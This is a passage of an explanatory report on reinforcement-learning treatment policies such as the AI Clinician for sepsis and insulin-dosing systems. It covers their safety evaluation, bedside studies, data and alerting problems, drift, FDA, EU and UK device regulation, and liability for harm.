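The retrained policy still made most of the unsafe recommendations. One likely reason is that the AI Clinician gives the same advice to everyone in a patient group. If only 10% of a group have a blood pressure below 55 mm Hg, withholding treatment from the group incurs an average penalty of 3 points per decision, which a small estimated gain in survival can outweigh. A separate rule in the software, which AMLAS allows for, could block every such recommendation, but it would also block the advice for patients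 in whom low pressure is acceptable.

The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to treat the low blood pressure that doctors had left alone. If many of those doctors had good reasons not to treat it, the penalty taught the policy to overtreat while still reducing the number of decisions counted as unsafe.

Festor and colleagues conclude that the policy became safer without losing much performance. Off-policy evaluation gave a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, and 0 would mean that about half the patients died under the clinicians' care. However, fewer than one in five of the MIMIC-III patients in the AI Clinician study died within 90 days. These scores cannot show whether the penalties would lead to more deaths.

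The study also left out known hazards, such as giving fluid boluses to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. It checked recommendations only in situations that arose under the clinicians' own treatment, but a patient treated by the policy for a day might end up in different situations. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and leave testing in working units for later.

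### XP1 in shadow mode

Shadow mode means running a system on real patient data without letting its output affect care. XP1 was meant to connect the AI Clinician to hospital records and check its advice on current British patients, because it had learned from older American records. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* records that the study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022 and was planned to last about 19 months.

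Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the registration of XP1, sets a target of only 15 participants at two London hospital trusts, Imperial College Healthcare and University College London Hospitals. Eligible patients were adults with likely or confirmed sepsis who stayed in intensive care for more than 24 hours. The study excluded patients who were not candidates for full treatment and those admitted after planned surgery, who often receive antibiotics without having sepsis.

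Off-duty senior intensive care doctors reviewed batches of patient data with the names removed. They stated the fluid and vasopressor doses they would give, saw the AI Clinician's doses, and then stated their own again. They also rated each suggested dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The researchers planned to record delays and freezes, and the share of required measurements available at any hour.

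This design records the doctor's choice before and after the advice, so it can separate agreement from influence. It cannot show whether the advice helps, because no patient receives the recommended dose. The sample is also too small to find rare errors. If each of 15 patients had 18 four-hour steps, and the retrained policy's recommendations were unsafe as often as in MIMIC-III, the doctors would see about five unsafe ones.

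### XP2 at the bedside

Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* registers a study of the system running in real time on dedicated computers at the bedside. The study covers three intensive care units at Imperial College Healthcare and one at University College London Hospitals. The target is 64 doctors and patients in total. Patients must be within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis and expected to survive for more than a day.

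Each time doctors use the system, they answer three questions: whether the dose seems appropriate, whether they will change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. Festor and colleagues asked doctors the last question in their 2025 simulation, so XP2 could show whether doctors would intervene as often with real patients as with a mannequin. The researchers also planned to count how many patients the system identified each week and how often it failed to respond. Doctors were to report faults in a form separate from the application, so that they could still report a server failure.

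XP2 was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial. In the XP1 registration, Imperial College London estimates that the AI Clinician could reduce sepsis deaths by 10% in relative terms, far less than its evaluation on past patient records suggested. If 30% of patients died under usual care, a trial would need about 7,100 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27%.

Neither registration shows results, and Imperial College London does not appear to have published any from XP1 or XP2. The XP2 registration describes XP1's shadow-mode tests in the past tense, which suggests they took place. However, FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, a copy of the XP1 entry reviewed in June 2026, still lists the enrolment of 15 as an estimate. Imperial College London planned to run XP2 from February to June 2023 and last updated the entry on the planned start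 date. The registry now lists XP2's status as unknown, and it is unclear whether it enrolled anyone.

The group also had approval, from December 2021, for a retrospective study of Imperial's own patients. HDR UK's *Retrospective Validation of the AI Clinician Algorithm for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* describes a plan to check whether patients who had received the dose the algorithm recommended did better, and to retrain the model on British data. The entry links to no results. The comparison of patient outcomes would again be open to confounding by indication.

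### Live data and missing results

Stored records cover a patient's whole stay, but a system at the bedside has only the data entered so far. Suppose a nurse takes blood for a lactate test at 11:50 and the laboratory reports the result at 12:40. If a research database files the result under the time of the sample, a policy trained on four-hour blocks learns to use it at noon. At the bedside, the policy would have to use an older lactate value or an estimate at noon.

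XP1 and XP2 divide the measurements into essential and optional ones. Developers have to decide what the software does when an essential value is missing. It can withhold advice, which leaves staff without it when they are busiest, or fill in an estimate, which may hide that nobody has taken the measurement. Showing on the screen how old each value is would help a doctor judge the advice.

A policy that does not use laboratory results could serve as a fallback. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* trained sepsis policies with and without laboratory values, and one that relied on heart and breathing measurements. All withheld treatment less often than clinicians, who gave neither fluid nor vasopressor in about 25% of steps. A comparison on past records cannot establish that such a fallback would give sensible advice for patients.

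Dose records are a harder problem than laboratory values. Poor dose records forced Komorowski and colleagues to leave most American units out of their test, and many hospitals presumably could not supply the data that the AI Clinician needs. Undetected errors are worse than missing data. For example, if a software update renamed the norepinephrine field and the feed then delivered zeros, a patient whose blood pressure was normal only because of a high dose would look like one who needs no drug.

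Much of the relevant information is not numerical. idw's *Intensivmedizin* (2026) describes REACT, a project led by the Charité hospital in Berlin that began in 2026. Its researchers are converting measurements and free text, such as doctors' notes, into FHIR, an international standard for exchanging health data. They plan to start with a display that compares antibiotic treatment with guidelines and another that warns of circulatory failure. Neither recommends doses of fluid or vasopressor.

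The clinicians who discussed a sepsis case with Darla and colleagues were often open to advice on later fluid and vasopressors only if they trusted the data behind it.

### Slow advice and fast changes

The AI Clinician learned from patient data in four-hour blocks, but a patient's blood pressure can collapse in minutes. Suppose the system recommends a norepinephrine dose at noon based on measurements from 08:00 to 12:00, and the patient's blood pressure falls at 12:10. The nurse raises the dose at once, but the screen shows the noon advice until the next update at 16:00. By then, the measurements used for that advice are four to eight hours old.

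Updating the advice every hour would keep it more current, but the policy learned the effects of doses over four hours. In simulated diabetes patients, Frost and colleagues found that policies did badly when their training data misrepresented the timing of decisions.

A dose recommended for a four-hour block is also hard to turn into an order. The recommended vasopressor dose is the highest of the block, which past patients may have received for only ten minutes. The fluid volume comes without a rate, so doctors would have to decide how fast to give it.

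The person who reads the advice is often not the one who changes the dose. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed five intensive care clinicians and three nurses at London hospitals. Nurses there watch the patient, and experienced nurses adjust vasopressors within limits that a doctor has prescribed, usually to reach a blood pressure target. In XP2, only senior doctors saw the system, and testing with nurses was left to later studies. A doctor would have to turn the recommendation into a new prescription or target before the nurse could act on it, and might be with another patient when the advice changes.

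Micocci and colleagues also presented a case with the AI Clinician's advice 4, 7 and 10 hours after the start of treatment. The patient was a 45-year-old woman weighing 146 kg, with a SOFA score of 15. Her doctors gave a vasopressor dose of 0.20 throughout (apparently in micrograms per kg per minute), whereas the AI Clinician recommended 0.01, then 0.07, then 0.05. It recommended about six times as much fluid as the doctors gave at hour 4 and about twice as much later, while she was producing little urine. In general, the AI Clinician tends to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give.

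The nurses objected to giving more fluid once blood pressure had reached its target, and a junior nurse was worried about fluid overload. A senior nurse could not understand why the system kept a small dose of vasopressor after that. The AI Clinician is rewarded for survival but not for reaching a pressure target, so its recommended dose does not have to fall once the target is reached. Nurses work towards a target and would see such advice as a mistake.

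One junior doctor said they would follow the system at night, when fewer colleagues are available, only if its advice was sensible and agreed with their own view. Otherwise they would rather ask a colleague. The system would then have the least effect when a second opinion is hardest to get. Because the interviews covered only eight participants and one unusual patient, they show problems that can occur but not how common they are.

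### Alarms and handover

The software can show its advice on a screen for doctors to check or interrupt staff with an alert. As a rough estimate, advice every four hours in a unit with ten sepsis patients means 60 recommendations a day. In the AI Clinician's test data, the clinicians' fluid volume was close to the recommended one 36% of the time. At that rate, an alert for every difference in fluid would sound about 38 times a day, or about 150 times with hourly advice. If the retrained policy made unsafe recommendations at the same rate as in MIMIC-III, roughly one of the 60 each day would meet one of the four hazard definitions.

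Alerts can work when they are rare and lead to an obvious action. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* describes software that uses live hospital records to flag patients who may have sepsis. Flagged patients had a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths and were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. These results come from routine care, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed. The researchers also studied how staff responded and found that the alert's design and its fit with their work mattered. A nurse or doctor who receives the sepsis alert knows to examine the patient and consider antibiotics, whereas staff alerted that a fluid volume is 100 ml below the recommended one must work out whether the difference matters.

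A doctor's reason for declining the software's advice can be lost at handover between shifts. For example, a doctor might decline advice to give more fluid at 19:00 because an ultrasound scan suggests that the heart is failing. If that reason is not recorded, the night doctor may accept the same advice at 20:00. The software could display earlier decisions and ask for a short reason whenever a doctor declines, although each question takes time. XP2 was designed to record whether doctors would change their prescription, but its registered outcomes do not include their reasons.

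### Monitoring for drift after installation

A policy that is safe when a hospital installs it can become unsafe as patients, equipment and usual treatment gradually change, a problem called drift. A new guideline or trial result can cause drift within months. For instance, if a hospital started vasopressors earlier, patients on a low dose would on average be less ill than patients on the same dose in the training data.

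Drift takes a long time to detect from deaths. If a unit admits 30 sepsis patients a month and 30% normally die, it would take nearly two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. A rise in unsafe recommendations can be detected sooner. If the system makes 60 recommendations a day and 1.9% are unsafe, staff would expect about 34 unsafe ones a month, so a doubling to 68 would stand out within weeks. Hospitals can also track missing values, the mix of patient groups, and how often doctors decline the advice. None of these measures shows that patients are doing well, but a sudden change in any of them is a reason to look for the cause.

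A single hospital has too few patients to correct the policy by retraining it on local data. The AI Clinician's original data contained only about ten steps for each of its 18,750 combinations of patient group and treatment. A hospital trust with 1,000 sepsis patients a year, at about 14 steps each, would collect fewer than one step per combination in a year. It would need more than a decade to match the original data, and by then its earliest records would be out of date.

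Using the system also changes the records. Once doctors follow its advice, their choices are no longer an independent comparison, and a model retrained on them learns partly from its own output. Storing each recommendation with the doctor's initial choice would let researchers tell the two apart. The developers would need to repeat the safety checks after any retraining, because the new version may make different mistakes.

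### Insulin dosing on ordinary wards

Learned dosing has gone further in diabetes. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed RL-DITR using the records of 12,981 hospital patients in China. One part of the system predicts how a patient's glucose will change, and the other learns insulin doses by practising on these predictions and imitating doctors. The system divides each day into seven time steps, before and after each meal and at bedtime.

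The researchers first tested the system on 40 past patients. Its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 units for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. They then connected it to the hospital's records and asked specialists to judge its advice for 20 patients. The specialists reviewed its dosing plans twice, at least two weeks apart, and adopted 77.5% of them the second time, more than they had the first time.

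Sixteen patients received insulin under the system's guidance for five days, and doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/l, and nobody had severe low blood sugar. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the system did better than usual care. The patients had entered hospital to improve their glucose control, and most would probably have improved anyway.

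*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a related system. The trial assigned 149 patients at three Shanghai hospitals to insulin doses from either the system or senior diabetes specialists. The system built on earlier work in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Ying and colleagues describe the system as machine learning on health records, not specifically as reinforcement learning.

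Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference of 2.7 percentage points had a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to count the system as no worse if the interval stayed above −6. It met that criterion, but the results did not show that it was better than the specialists. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

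Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations (98.9%), so the trial measured the effect of the advice when it was almost always followed. A sepsis trial could not count on such high adoption. The protocol called for doctors to base doses on the system, and the task made this easy because they could review the software's doses for the next 24 hours on the morning round and see the result within a day.

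| | Patients in the insulin studies | Sepsis patients in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for treatment | Poorly controlled diabetes, without severe infection or surgery | Life-threatening infection with organ failure |
| Changes in dose | Reviewed once a day in the 2025 trial | Sometimes several times an hour |
| Main measure of success | Glucose, within hours | Survival, after weeks |
| Treatments that interact | Mainly insulin, other diabetes drugs and meals | Fluid, vasopressors, steroids, sedation and ventilation |

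The same differences limit how far the insulin results apply to intensive care. Ying and colleagues excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and did not study patients whose glucose had risen because of acute illness or steroids, which are common causes of high glucose in intensive care.

Automatic pumps handle faster changes. ADA Meeting News describes AIDING, a randomised American trial of pumps that use a glucose sensor to adjust insulin every few minutes. This trial, too, enrolled adults outside intensive care.

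One insulin system comes closer to the intensive care population. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes GLUCOSE, which learned from the records of 5,228 patients. Its average dosing error was 0.9 units, compared with 1.97 for clinicians, but the difference was smaller in an external dataset, at 1.90 units compared with 2.24. It also did about as well as senior clinicians or better. The researchers tested it on records and by expert review, but have not yet reported using it to treat patients.

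## Regulation and responsibility

Hospitals can try out dosing software in research studies, but a company must comply with medical device law to sell it. Such a product might read the blood pressure, lactate, urine output and current norepinephrine dose of a patient with septic shock from the hospital record every hour, apply a policy learned from past patients, and display one recommended vasopressor dose. A doctor or nurse would then decide whether to give it.

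### The four criteria in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, so its makers need no FDA review. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how FDA intends to apply the law.

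| Criterion | FDA's interpretation | The hourly vasopressor software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring systems | Repeated measurements are a pattern; one routine reading generally is not | Fails, because it uses hourly blood pressure |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Includes laboratory results and other facts whose relevance accepted sources support | Lactate results qualify, but repeated pressure readings do not |
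| 3. Supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | A list of options qualifies; a specific treatment instruction does not | Fails, because it gives one dose |
| 4. Lets the professional review the basis of the advice independently | Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify | Fails, because shock is an emergency |

A product that fails even one criterion is a device. The closest example in the guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes, is software that analyses hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings to detect deterioration. FDA counts it as a device, partly because hourly readings form a pattern.

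A developer could try to meet the first criterion by giving the policy only the latest blood pressure, since FDA treats a single reading as ordinary medical information. But this would discard the patient's earlier course and probably make the advice worse. FDA might still see a pattern if the product took a new reading every hour.

The January revision relaxed the third criterion. FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, calls the change a significant departure from the 2022 version, which required software to offer more than one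 recommendation.

This does not help the vasopressor product, which fails other criteria too. It would also be hard to argue that only one dose is appropriate for a patient in shock. The guidance gives examples of single recommendations but no test for deciding when the alternatives are inappropriate. A policy that returned a set of near-equivalent doses would meet the third criterion more easily but still fail the first and fourth.

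### Urgent decisions and reviewable reasoning

FDA objects to time-critical software because a clinician in a hurry cannot check the basis of a recommendation and may simply accept it. The guidance therefore treats sepsis alarm software as a device. At *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an online meeting for industry in March, FDA staff explained that time pressure now counts only under the fourth criterion. They also said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that advice about harm within 24 hours does not always fail that criterion.

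Whether FDA regulates the software therefore depends more on the decision it supports than on the hospital unit where clinicians use it. FDA's examples of software that can go unregulated include a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluid. A product that offered a few fluid plans on the morning round might qualify, but one that adjusted norepinephrine through the night would not.

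To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers tell clinicians:

- the purpose of the software, and the users and patients it is for;
- the measurements it needs and their required quality;
- how the developers built and validated it, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing values.

A large training set does not make up for gaps in this information. In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. FDA still considers it a device because clinicians cannot see which inputs it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the advice.

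FDA does not exclude software just because its model is complicated. Staff at the March meeting confirmed that software based on a large language model can qualify if it lets clinicians review the basis of its recommendations. For a learned treatment policy, however, a description of the method may not be enough for a proper review. If the maker of the vasopressor product listed its inputs and replaced its neural network with a short decision tree, a doctor could check that the software had applied its rule correctly but still could not tell whether the rule was right.

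Cooley points out that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. Newer medical evidence also supports this concern, including the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. The evidence is weaker for FDA's further claim that urgency makes the bias worse. For example, the doctors in the London simulation were under no time pressure.

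Because the product is a device, its maker needs FDA authorisation before selling it. There are three main routes. A 510(k) submission must show that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices. Software that doses vasopressors from a learned policy has no obvious equivalent, so its maker would probably need De Novo or premarket approval.

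### Changing the policy after clearance

A manufacturer generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a policy can change its advice for many patients. To avoid a review for every update, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. FDA recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission. The guidance also sets out when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

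FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance, which the 2025 text replaced, included two hypothetical examples close to intensive care. One is software that warns of instability in intensive care patients. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin. If the retrained model can also predict instability in advance, the maker needs a new submission before claiming this, because the plan did not cover prediction.

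The second is software that recommends ventilator settings. Under its plan, the maker can retrain the model for a patient group that had too little data in the original, and must test the new version against patients' outcomes and adverse events. If the maker has to use a reference standard other than the one in the protocol, it probably needs a new submission, even though the plan included the retraining.

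The vasopressor product is harder to test than an alarm because no record shows the correct dose. The maker could try to show that each new version does not raise mortality, but this would take too many patients. If 30% of patients die and the accepted margin is 2 percentage points, a randomised comparison of the old and new versions would need about 16,500 patients for an 80% chance of success.

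A workable plan for updating the policy would have to rely on indirect checks. It could fix the inputs and the maximum dose, and allow a new version only if that version made no more clearly unsafe recommendations than the old one and rarely differed from it by more than a set amount. Specialists could review a sample of cases where the two versions differed. These checks would show that the new version was similar to the old one, but not that it was better. A retrained policy that made very different recommendations would in effect be a new treatment strategy, and the FDA would have good reason to ask for new clinical evidence.

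Under the 2024 text, deviating from the plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", which allows FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction. If a competitor seeks clearance by comparison with a device that has a plan, it has to compare its product with the version from before any changes under the plan, which prevents small changes from accumulating unnoticed across products.

The rules for monitoring devices in use are less settled. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a set of agency slides, describes draft guidance in which the FDA asks makers for a plan to monitor performance after sale, because drift can be hard to notice. In late 2025, the FDA was still asking for public comments on how to measure how these devices perform in real use.

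### Closed-loop control

If the maker connected the software to an infusion pump so that it changed the dose by itself, additional FDA recommendations would apply. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers such devices, and its examples include systems that adjust fluid or vasoactive drugs according to blood pressure. FDA says these devices can make dosing more consistent and reduce staff workload, but can also introduce new hazards, including flaws in the algorithm and users who trust the automation too much.

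The maker would have to consider every part of the system, from sensor to pump. A blood pressure line can kink or disconnect, and a controller that took the false reading as real could give a dangerous dose. The FDA's guidance covers sensors, pumps, control algorithms, safety features, the user interface and staff training. It also discusses animal tests, tests run entirely in simulation, and hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real equipment is connected to a simulated patient.

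Animal studies and simulated circulations are suitable for testing a controller that holds blood pressure at a target, but they cannot show whether a policy trained on survival saves patients. FDA's document makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, and asks makers of controllers that use it to discuss their designs and test plans with the agency.

### Device class and the AI Act in the European Union

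Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software for a medical purpose such as treatment is generally a device. The regulation has no four-part exemption for decision support like the one in American law. Rule 11 in Annex VIII sets the software's class. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health (class IIb) or death or irreversible deterioration (class III).

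A wrong vasopressor dose can kill, so on a literal reading the product is in class III, the highest. The maker might argue for class IIb because a clinician checks each dose. Either way, the device must be reviewed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. Class III devices also need a clinical investigation in patients, with some exceptions. If the software controlled the pump, Rule 22 would explicitly put the closed-loop system in class III.

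The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess the device. The vasopressor software meets both conditions. Its maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and give hospitals clear instructions. The maker must also design the system so that people can oversee it, understand the risk of automation bias, and override the output.

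The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
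| Systems in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the amended Article 113, the second row applies to the vasopressor software. The law firm Freshfields attributes the delay partly to the technical standards, which would not have been ready in time. The Medical Device Regulation is already in force, so the maker still needs a device assessment before selling the product.

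The AI Act applies to medical devices together with device law, and the two overlap. Both require risk management and technical documentation, for example. The Omnibus moved machinery, but not medical devices, to a lighter regime in which machinery law will absorb the AI requirements (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). For medical devices, a new Article 2(13) allows the EU to limit particular AI Act duties where product law gives equal or better protection, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A company developing the vasopressor software now therefore does not know exactly which AI duties will apply when the software reaches the market.

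The AI Act requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified, but retraining does not count as a substantial modification if the maker specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. This resembles the American change control plan and has the same weakness for dosing policies, because somebody still has to define a test that the retrained version must pass. A hospital that substantially modified the software, for instance by retraining it on local patients outside the maker's plan, could take on the provider's legal duties.

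### Device rules and clinical safety standards in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from EU directives older than the current Medical Device Regulation. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The British classes predate software of this kind, and much decision-support software has entered the market in class I, the lowest class, in which makers declare their own compliance. The vasopressor product could therefore face much less outside review in Great Britain than in the EU. In 2022 the government announced plans to move higher-risk software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to collect and review safety data after sale.

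The National Health Service has its own clinical safety standards for health software, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the software's makers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that install and use it. Both require a hazard log, a written safety case and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. A maker's safety case could include evidence like the hazard analysis of the AI Clinician.

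Two standards make sense because some hazards come from the software and others from the hospital. The renamed norepinephrine field, which sends the software zeros instead of doses, involves both. Under DCB0129, the maker should have foreseen missing or implausible doses and made the software withhold its advice. Under DCB0160, the hospital should check the data feed after every update and decide what staff do when the advice disappears. Neither standard requires proof that the software improves treatment, so a safety case could be thorough even if the policy had no benefit.

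### Evidence when the best treatment is unknown

Regulators usually judge a diagnostic program by comparing its answers with the correct ones. A dosing policy has no such set of correct answers, so the evidence it needs depends largely on what its maker claims for it.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Doses stay within limits that specialists accept | Tests on past records and simulated patients, then shadow mode | Whether the advice helps anyone |
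| Patients spend more time at their target blood pressure | A randomised trial with hundreds of patients | Whether more patients survive |
| Fewer patients die | A randomised trial with thousands of patients | Which patients benefit |

The second claim is attractive to a company because it can be tested in a smaller trial. If time at target varied between patients with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 500 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point improvement. Detecting the fall in mortality that the AI Clinician's developers hoped for would take about 7,100 patients.

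FDA has accepted blood pressure as evidence before. In 2017 it approved angiotensin II, a vasopressor, based on a trial that measured the rise in pressure after three hours. Requiring every dosing tool to prove a survival benefit would also set a higher standard than doctors' own dosing has ever met.

The comparison with a drug is limited because angiotensin II gives doctors another way to raise blood pressure and leaves them to decide when that is worthwhile, whereas the policy recommends when to do it. Steroid trials have shown that patients can come out of shock faster without surviving more often. It would also be odd to market a policy trained to maximise survival for its control of blood pressure, since it may recommend doses that miss the target when they are predicted to improve survival. A regulator that accepted the weaker claim about blood pressure could at least require the label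 to state that nobody had shown an effect on survival.

In its ventilator example, the FDA requires validation against patient outcomes but does not explain how to rule out confounding by indication, so a company might try to meet the requirement with only a concordance analysis.

### Liability for harm

If a patient dies after a doctor has followed or overruled the software, the family could sue the doctor, the hospital or the maker. Regulatory clearance of the software does not settle such a claim. Courts generally judge a doctor by the care that competent colleagues would have given. In England, doctors can defend a decision by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion supports it, provided that opinion is logical.

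This standard discourages clinicians from following unusual advice. Other doctors would also have rejected a high recommended dose and given the usual one, but perhaps none would have followed a recommendation to give a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure. Following the software is legally safest when it agrees with usual practice, in which case it doesn't change the treatment. The legal position would change if a trial showed a survival benefit and guidelines adopted the advice, because doctors would then have to justify ignoring it.

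Proving that a decision caused a death is also difficult. Suppose the software's advice lowers mortality from 33% to 29% and harms nobody. A doctor overrules it, and the patient dies. Of every 33 patients who die without the advice, it would have saved four, so the chance that it would have saved this one is 12%. Courts usually require proof that a mistake more likely than not caused the harm, and 12% is too low to meet that standard.

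It is also hard to prove that bad advice caused a patient's death. If an unsafe recommendation raised the risk of death from 30% to 45%, it would account for 15 of every 45 deaths, or 33%. On statistics alone, advice would have to more than double the risk before a court could blame it for a particular death. Details of the case can change this, and some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival. Other injuries, such as dead fingertips after an extreme vasopressor dose, are easier to trace to their cause.

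Claims against the maker depend on the country and the type of authorisation. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in Riegel v. Medtronic blocks most state-law claims over the design of devices with full premarket approval. Clearance through the less demanding 510(k) route usually gives the company no such protection.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Makers are liable for defects that cause harm even if they were not negligent, including defects that arise from updates under their control. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. That could help a family who cannot examine a neural network, but they may still find it hard to show that a defect likely caused a death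 when a third of similar patients die anyway.

Hospitals are responsible for how they install the software, train staff and respond to faults. If a hospital ignored repeated reports that the displayed lactate values were out of date, a court might find it at fault even if the software had worked correctly and the doctor had acted properly. In any of these disputes, a court could reconstruct the decision from a log of the data available at each hour, the policy version, the recommended dose, the doctor's choice and the reason for any refusal.
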